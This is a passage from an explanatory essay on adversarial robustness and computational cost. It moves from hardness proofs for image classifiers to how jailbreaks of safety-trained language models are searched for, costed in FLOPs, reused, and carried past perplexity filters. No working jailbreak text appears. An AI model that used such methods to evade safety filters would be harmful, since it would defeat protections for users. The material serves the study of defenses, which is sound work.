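The signature construction of Garg and colleagues can start from a problem that no efficient learner can solve robustly. The resulting problem still has no efficiently learnable classifier that withstands attackers with unlimited computation, but it has one that withstands attackers with limited computation.

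### Worst-case networks and typical ones

*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proves that deciding whether a ReLU network has an adversarial example within a given L∞ distance is NP-complete. So if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time attack can find an adversarial example in every case where one exists.

The proof offers defenders limited reassurance because it relies on specially built networks. Marro and Lombardi take a logical formula and construct a ReLU network that computes it, so an attacker who finds a misclassified input has also found a solution to the formula. As is normal in such proofs, they chose these networks without regard to how likely such networks are in practice, and they stress that the result concerns the worst case.

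A problem can be NP-complete even if nearly all of its instances are easy, so NP-completeness is too weak a guarantee for cryptography. A cipher would be worthless if only one key in a billion were hard to break. Similarly, a classifier would gain little if attacks failed only on networks built from logical formulas. In the definition of computational robustness, the referee therefore draws the input at random, and the attacker must fail on nearly all of the inputs that count.

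Ordinary attacks come close to the best possible result on small trained networks. Marro and Lombardi ran seven attacks on small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks for which they could also compute the exact distance to the nearest input with a different label. The best result from the seven overestimated that distance by an average of 2.04% to 4.65%, depending on the setting. Exact distances are available only for small networks, so these results don't show how close attacks come on large ones, but they give no sign that training produces the hard cases in the proof.

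They also proved that the defender's task is harder still in the worst case. The two problems look like this:

$$\text{attack: } \exists x'\; f(x')\ne f(x)\qquad\qquad \text{robust training: } \exists\theta\;\forall x'\; f_\theta(x')=f_\theta(x)$$

In both, x′ ranges over the inputs within the perturbation budget, and θ stands for the network's weights. An attacker has to find one bad input, while a defender has to find weights for which no bad input exists, which is hard to check even for a single choice of weights. Robust training belongs to a class of problems, written Σ₂ᴾ, that theorists expect to stay hard even for someone who could solve every NP problem instantly. Marro and Lombardi think this helps explain why attackers keep breaking new defenses. It may, but their theorem about training is a worst-case result, like their theorem about attacks.

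Their proof-of-concept defense, Counter-Attack, reverses the asymmetry. It runs an exact attack on every input to measure how robust the network is there. This rules out adversarial examples within a chosen distance ε, and finding ones at a larger distance is Σ₂ᴾ-hard in the worst case. However, the defender must solve an NP-hard problem for each prediction, which takes much more computation than DiffPure's hundred runs of a diffusion model.

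### Counting queries instead of computation

In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) proved lower bounds on the number of queries an attacker needs, rather than on computation. Their attacker has unlimited computation and knows the task and the training method, but not the training examples or the random choices made in training. The attacker can learn about the trained classifier only by submitting inputs and seeing the labels. The query complexity is the smallest number of queries that gives an attacker a 99% chance of reaching at least half the error rate possible with full knowledge of the classifier.

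Their main theorem uses a counting argument. With two possible labels, q queries can return at most 2^q different sequences of answers, so the attacker can choose between at most 2^q plans for altering inputs. If each plan works against only one in 1,000 of the classifiers that training might have produced, the attacker needs about ten queries to pick a suitable plan. Attackers therefore need more queries when the training method produces less predictable decision boundaries.

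Nearest-neighbour classification, which gives each input the label of the most similar training example, does well by this measure. Głuch and Urbanke tested it on points from two parallel line segments, one for each class. Each part of the boundary depends only on the few training points nearby, so learning about one part doesn't help an attacker with distant ones. The attacker therefore needs a number of queries at least proportional to the number of training examples. If the learner instead separates the segments with a straight line, an attacker can locate the line with two short searches, however many examples the learner used.

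For a simple neural network trained to tell two concentric spheres apart, they argue that the number of queries an attacker needs grows at least in proportion to the dimension d. They prove this for a simplified model of the network's errors and conjecture that the real network is no easier to attack. In an earlier experiment with 500 dimensions, such a network misclassified an estimated one point in 10²⁰, but small changes could make it misclassify half of all points.

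These bounds are low compared with the number of queries attackers can make. Another of their theorems applies when every point near the data is about equally unlikely to be misclassified. If such a classifier errs on one input in a million and has adversarial examples for half of all inputs, the theorem guarantees that an attacker needs at least about 17 queries. Square Attack uses up to 5,000 on a single image. Głuch and Urbanke say that a defense that forced attackers to make a number of queries exponential in d would arguably solve the problem, but they have no such defense.

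A query limit restricts what attackers can find out about a classifier, but not how much they can compute from what they know. Głuch and Urbanke could therefore prove their bounds without assuming that P ≠ NP. For the same reason, the bounds no longer apply once the attacker has a copy of the network, as in most of the tests in this debate. Attackers who know the training examples may need no queries either, because with unlimited computation they can repeat the training and study the result. The signature construction relies on a computation limit instead, so it holds up against an attacker who knows everything about the classifier but can't forge signatures.

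### The refuted Exponential Time Hypothesis

P ≠ NP would mean that some problems in NP take more than polynomial time, but not how much more. Theorists long relied on a stronger conjecture for that, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem for formulas built from clauses of three variables or their negations. The hypothesis held that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^{cn} steps on formulas with n variables, for some constant c above zero.

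In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow sets out the consequences in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The new algorithm handles a formula with n variables and m clauses in time

$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\;2^{O\left(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

The exponent grows more slowly than n, so it eventually falls below cn for every positive c. The refutation also rules out SETH, a stronger version of the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another refutation, with an algorithm that also counts a formula's solutions. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports a simpler one from November.

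Most of the theorems about attackers never used the hypothesis:

| Result | What it relies on | Effect of the refutation |
|---|---|---|
| Mahloujifar and Mahmoody: fast attacks on independent inputs | No unproved assumption | None |
| Garg and colleagues: signature-checking classifier | One-way functions that take exponential time to invert | Rules out some candidate functions |
| Garg and colleagues: a gap implies hard NP problems | No unproved assumption | None |
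| Bubeck and colleagues: robust learning needs exponentially many queries | A learner that sees only averages | None |
| Bubeck and colleagues: robust learning is as hard as breaking a generator | A cryptographic assumption about arithmetic modulo N | None directly |
| Marro and Lombardi: no fast attack works on every ReLU network | P ≠ NP | None |
| Głuch and Urbanke: minimum numbers of queries | An attacker who doesn't know the training data | None |

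Marro and Lombardi's translation of formulas into networks, combined with the refuted hypothesis, would have extended their theorem by suggesting that the hardest ReLU networks take exponential time to attack. That is now false for networks built from 3-SAT formulas, because an attacker could recover the formula and run the new algorithm. Other ReLU networks might still take exponential time. The statements that people derived from the hypothesis have lost their support, but as Fortnow points out on Computational Complexity, its failure doesn't make them false.

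The signature construction gets its short signatures from one-way functions that take exponential time to invert. Inverting a function amounts to solving a 3-SAT formula with roughly one variable for each step needed to compute it. If a function of k bits takes about k steps to compute, the new algorithm inverts it in less than exponential time, so the construction can no longer use it. If the function takes k² steps, the formula has about k² variables, and trying all 2^k inputs is faster than using the new algorithm.

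The construction would also work under the weaker assumption that inverting the function takes roughly 2^{√k} steps. The signatures would then be longer, but still very short compared with the whole input. The new algorithm does not come close to refuting this weaker assumption.

P versus NP remains open. Showing that P = NP would require a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT, and the new one is far slower. For a formula with a million variables, log log n/√log n is about 0.97 (logarithms to base 2), so unless the constant hidden in the bound is small, the bound is no better than trying every combination. Fortnow adds that the algorithm gives nothing new for other NP problems such as the travelling salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

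A proof that P = NP would rule out computational robustness in this formal sense, because a polynomial-time attacker could then find adversarial examples almost as often as they exist. Proving P ≠ NP would not be enough to establish robustness, since it would guarantee only that some instances of some problems are hard, and a defender needs the search for adversarial examples to be hard on nearly every photograph.

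## Whether language models change the argument

For a time, adversarial examples for text seemed hard to find, though nobody has shown that those for photographs are. Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and their developers train them to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply anyway. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) argued that threat models for text should limit the attacker's computation, counted in runs of the model, instead of using a norm. Their reasons are worth testing on image classifiers too.

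### Why text has no natural perturbation budget

People look at photographs, so an attacker may want changes that nobody notices. Jain and colleagues point out that nobody inspects most prompts, so hiding an attack has little value. The only firm limit on the attack's text is the amount a model can process at once, which is usually too large to constrain the attacker.

A deeper reason is that researchers can recognise a failure without limiting the prompt at all, since instructions for making explosives, for example, are harmful whatever the prompt was (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*).

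This removes the best argument for limiting the size of the perturbation but not the amount of search, namely that ε helps decide which answers are mistakes. Every search does at least use computation.

Researchers could still cap the length of the text an attacker adds. But while a larger ε never hurts an image attacker, who can ignore the extra room, a longer string can make a text attack with fixed computation less successful, because there are more combinations to search. In one test by Jain and colleagues, strings of 10 tokens succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 34% for 5 tokens and 32% for 20. A limit on computation therefore already discourages very long strings.

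### Why the search was slow

Text is harder to attack than images because tokens are discrete. PGD works on images because it can raise the loss by changing pixel values slightly. In text, the attacker has to replace one token with another. The gradient only estimates the effect of a tiny change in the numbers that represent a token, so its estimate may be wrong for a full replacement. The number of candidates doesn't explain the difficulty, since a string of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 can take about 10⁹⁰ forms, far fewer than the number of allowed versions of a CIFAR-10 image.

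Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the leading attack of 2023, therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist replacements, then runs the model on hundreds of them and keeps the best. Rando and colleagues describe this kind of search as extremely inefficient and close to random.

Jain and colleagues reported that the attack takes 513,000 model evaluations for 500 steps on two models. This total is consistent with one gradient and 512 candidates per model at each step. They noted that a single gradient can fool an image classifier, and estimated that the attack on language models takes five to six orders of magnitude more computation. Because the attack already takes so much computation, they thought a defense that made the search much longer would be worth having.

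The comparison understates how much computation attacks on image classifiers can need. One gradient may be enough against an undefended network, but Mosbach and colleagues used up to 2 million gradient steps on a single defended MNIST image. On the scale that cryptographers use, 513,000 operations is only about 19 bits, although each operation here is a run of a large model.

Slow attacks also hinder defenders. Adversarial training on images typically needs fewer than ten gradient steps per training step, whereas a single text attack could take hours on several GPUs. Jain and colleagues therefore trained on human-written prompts, which changed the success rate of optimised attacks by less than one percentage point.

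Jain and colleagues' best evidence that slow search helps defenders came from a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is. Optimised strings look like gibberish, and the filter caught all or nearly all of them. When the attackers also tried to keep perplexity low, the search could not achieve both aims, and their success rate soon fell below that of harmful requests with no attack added. The filter also rejected about one in ten ordinary prompts. Jain and colleagues warned that better search methods might change these results, and that text security would then look more like image security.

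### What has changed since 2023

The search now takes much less computation. *Mask-GCG* (2025) lists several faster variants of the 2023 attack, including one that uses a small model to screen candidates for the large one. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) divides the attacker's computation between improving the prompt and drawing several answers to it, whereas the usual method checks one answer at the end. Dividing the computation this way matched the usual method's results with up to 100 times less of it, a saving of up to 6.6 bits. In *Claudini* (2026), an AI agent designs new search algorithms and tests them at a fixed amount of computation. *TROPT* (2026) notes that small changes in implementation have brought large gains in the past, so the computation measured for an attack may depend as much on the code as on the model.

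Attackers have also beaten the perplexity filter. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *A Realistic Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, built a simpler one that counts how often each token follows another in a trillion tokens of ordinary text. For a window of eight tokens w₁ to w₈, the perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\left(\prod_{i=2}^{8}\frac{1}{P(w_i\mid w_{i-1})}\right)^{1/7}$$

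If each token follows the previous one with probability 1/100, the perplexity is 100. The threshold of 38,276 lets through 99.9% of ordinary text. A jailbreak counts in the threat model only if every window of its text passes the filter and the attacker used fewer than 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations in total. The filter thus partly replaces ε as a limit on the attacker's inputs, with the advantage that an operator can enforce it.

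A later version of the work compares filters on 50 harmful requests to a safety-trained model, Llama2-7b, using the strongest attack they had adapted:

| Filter | Attack success | Median operations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 3.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| Token-pair counts | 62% | 5.2 × 10¹⁶ |
| The language model's own perplexity | 62% | 2.3 × 10¹⁷ |

The last filter is the kind that Jain and colleagues had found hard to beat. The search needed about 4.5 times as much computation against it as against the token-pair filter, yet the attack succeeded just as often. Boreiko and colleagues say that the extra computation gives a "false sense" of robustness. They include computation in the threat model but, like Athalye and colleagues, they don't consider a defense more robust because it is slow to break.

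### Counting floating-point operations

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication. For a language model with N parameters reading or writing L tokens, the standard estimates are

$$C_{\text{forward}}\approx 2NL\qquad\qquad C_{\text{backward}}\approx 4NL$$

because each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, and working back to the gradient takes about twice as much. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore uses about 1.4 trillion FLOPs, or 1.4 TFLOPs, to read 100 tokens. At that length, the 513,000 evaluations of 2023 come to roughly 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs.

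The same unit covers attacks that work in very different ways. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, compare GCG with a method in which a second language model rewrites the request after each refusal, and with a method that tries ready-made templates. They charge one step of GCG as

$$c=2N(128+3)L_{p}+2NL_{r}+2N_JL_J$$

The first term covers 128 candidate prompts of L_p tokens, plus a gradient counted as three forward passes to allow for overheads. The second term covers the model's answer of L_r tokens, and the third covers the judge, a separate model that decides whether the answer is harmful. Only the last two terms apply to a template attack. The rewriting attack also requires 2N_A L_A for the model that does the rewriting.

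For a target with 8 billion parameters, a prompt of 100 tokens and an answer of 250, the first term is about 210 TFLOPs and the second is 4 TFLOPs. Counting queries to the target would weight a GCG step and a template equally, although the GCG step takes dozens of times as much computation before judging.

A FLOP count doesn't depend on the processor, unlike the running time in Sheatsley and colleagues' budget formula. But it doesn't determine whether an attack would meet a deadline or stay within an operator's query limit, so *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for testing language models, records queries, running time and FLOPs separately.

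### Risk-compute curves

Ehghaghi and colleagues tested ten models with 200 harmful requests from one benchmark and 100 from another, allowing each attack up to ten steps per request. They plotted the attack's success rate against the average computation used per request, and read off the computation at which the rate reached 50%.

Suppose each step takes 10 TFLOPs and, of four requests, one succeeds at the first step, one succeeds at the second and two fail at both. After two steps, the attacker has used 10 + 20 + 20 + 20 = 70 TFLOPs, an average of 17.5 per request. The curve reaches 50% at 17.5 TFLOPs per request, but the attacker has used 35 TFLOPs per success. The table gives this 50% point, in TFLOPs per request, for the larger benchmark.

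| Model | GCG | Rewriting | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 (8 billion parameters), base model | 59.3 | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Tulu 3, after training on example answers | not reached | not reached | 52.4 |
| Tulu 3, after further training on preferences | 521.2 | 79.9 | 40.9 |
| Tulu 3, after final reinforcement learning | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
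| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, with extra safety training | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

The absolute figures are rough. The judge alone should use at least 29 TFLOPs per attempt, based on the formula and the text lengths that Ehghaghi and colleagues report, and this is more than several of the totals in the table.

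Even so, an attacker facing the final Tulu 3 model would be unlikely to choose GCG, which needed about 20 times as much computation as the templates, so making GCG even slower would not protect that model. Extra safety training somewhat increased the computation needed to attack Qwen3 with rewriting and templates, but made it easier to attack with GCG. The computation needed also varied about fivefold between kinds of harmful request on the same model.

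Going from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters increased the computation GCG needed by a factor of 20. Each step takes about 14 times as much computation on a model 14 times as large, so most of the increase would have occurred even with the same number of steps. The defender's computation rises just as much, as it does with larger image networks.

"Not reached" means not reached within ten steps, whereas the 2023 attack ran for 500 steps. Ten-step tests had already proved misleading for logit pairing. The Tulu 3 model trained only on example answers may be harder to break than its successors, but ten steps of GCG are too few to show this.

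The attacks also cost little. A full run of GCG on 200 requests took three to ten GPU-hours, or 3 to 10 cents per request at $2 an hour. The price of even the most expensive of these attacks would deter almost nobody.

### When both sides spend more

The computation an attacker needs also depends on what the defender does. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, studied this mostly with language models turned into classifiers, for example to detect spam. The models ranged from 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters. The attacks added a short string to each text, and the defense was adversarial training in repeated rounds.

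Attack success rose smoothly as the attacker used more computation, with or without adversarial training. On the spam task, an attack succeeded about half the time when it used a millionth of a model's pretraining computation on each text. After adversarial training with a hundred-thousandth of the pretraining computation, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

Howe and colleagues then measured how much computation an attacker needs to keep a 2% success rate as the defender trains for longer. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the slope was below 1 for every model size, so the attacker could offset a doubling of the defender's training computation by less than doubling its own, and would gain if both doubled. With a slope of 0.5, for instance, the attacker would need only 1.4 times as much computation to keep the same success rate.

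Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably better at resisting attacks. On the spam task, one model did worse than another with a fiftieth of its parameters. With adversarial training, increasing model size shifted the advantage towards the defender, and Howe and colleagues suggest that sufficiently large models might eventually take more computation to attack than to defend. They are extrapolating from one kind of defense, though, and no model trained against adversarial strings at the end of a text reliably resisted strings at the beginning.

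The defender trains the model once, and that training protects every later prediction, while the attacker in these experiments has to run a new attack for every text. Equal amounts of computation on the graph therefore favour the defender more than they seem to. The defender loses this advantage if one successful string works many times.

### One search, many uses

Once someone has found a jailbreak that works, anyone can reuse it by sending a message, without repeating the search. Boreiko and colleagues acknowledge that, under their own measure, a table of ready-made jailbreaks would count as an attack using zero FLOPs. They add that two of the attacks they tested start from text prepared in advance, which hides some of the work involved. The low-compute templates in *Risk Under Pressure* have the same advantage, since nobody counted the work of the people who invented them.

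If a search costs S, each attempt to use the result costs c, and an attempt works with probability q, then over n attempts the average cost of a success is

$$\frac{S/n+c}{q}$$

If a search costs $100, each attempt using its result costs a tenth of a cent, and half the attempts succeed, the average cost per success is $2.00 after 100 attempts, 2.2 cents after 10,000, and 0.22 cents after a million. A defense that made the search ten times as expensive would raise the last figure only to 0.4 cents.

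Boreiko and colleagues reply that developers will probably patch known jailbreaks, so each will work only briefly. Patching keeps n small in the formula. If a developer blocks the string after 100 attempts, a tenfold increase in search cost raises the cost of a success from $2 to $20. Rando and colleagues agree that developers often patch their models as soon as someone reports an attack. But users who share a jailbreak privately don't report it, and a developer can't patch a copy of a model that someone has already downloaded.

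An attacker can also search on one model and use the result on another, though less reliably. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised strings on a model whose weights they had and tried them on Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters. The strings worked on 15% of requests, and searching beyond the first few steps brought little improvement. At q = 0.15, the example above still costs only 7.3 cents per success after 10,000 attempts.

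Attackers can also reuse image attacks to some extent. A spammer who has found one altered picture that passes a filter can upload it thousands of times. Moving the perturbation to a different picture is less reliable, because a change that makes the network classify one cat as a dog may not work on another cat. A single precomputed pattern can work on many pictures, as in the Pong attack, but usually less well than one computed for each picture. So the more distinct pictures an attacker needs, the less reuse weakens an image classifier defense that relies on attacks requiring a lot of computation.

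### What carries back to image classifiers

The argument for replacing ε with a limit on computation doesn't apply to images, because it depends on harmful answers being harmful whatever the prompt. A threat model for images still needs a limit on the perturbation, even if it also limits computation.

Attacks on image networks also don't need the large amount of computation that searching for a jailbreak can take. If one gradient of an image network takes ten billion FLOPs, then PGD with 1,000 steps from each of ten starts uses 100 TFLOPs. That is a fifth of what GCG needed for the final Tulu 3 model, and about the same as the rewriting attack. Twenty steps from one start use 0.2 TFLOPs. The longer attack therefore takes little computation even by the standards of jailbreaks, which weakens designers' objection that it takes too much.

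This way of counting computation also applies to image defenses. A risk-compute curve for an image defense would put PGD, Square Attack and an attack with 40 gradient samples per step on one axis, which step counts can't do. It would also count every run of the denoising network in attacks on DiffPure. Like any test with known attacks, it can't establish the minimum computation needed to break the defense.

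Reuse also changes the economic case for bounding an attacker's computation in image attacks. The bank could tolerate a $1 million search for a $100 gain only by assuming that the attacker could use the result just a few times. After 10,000 successful uses, the attacker's gains equal the cost of the search.
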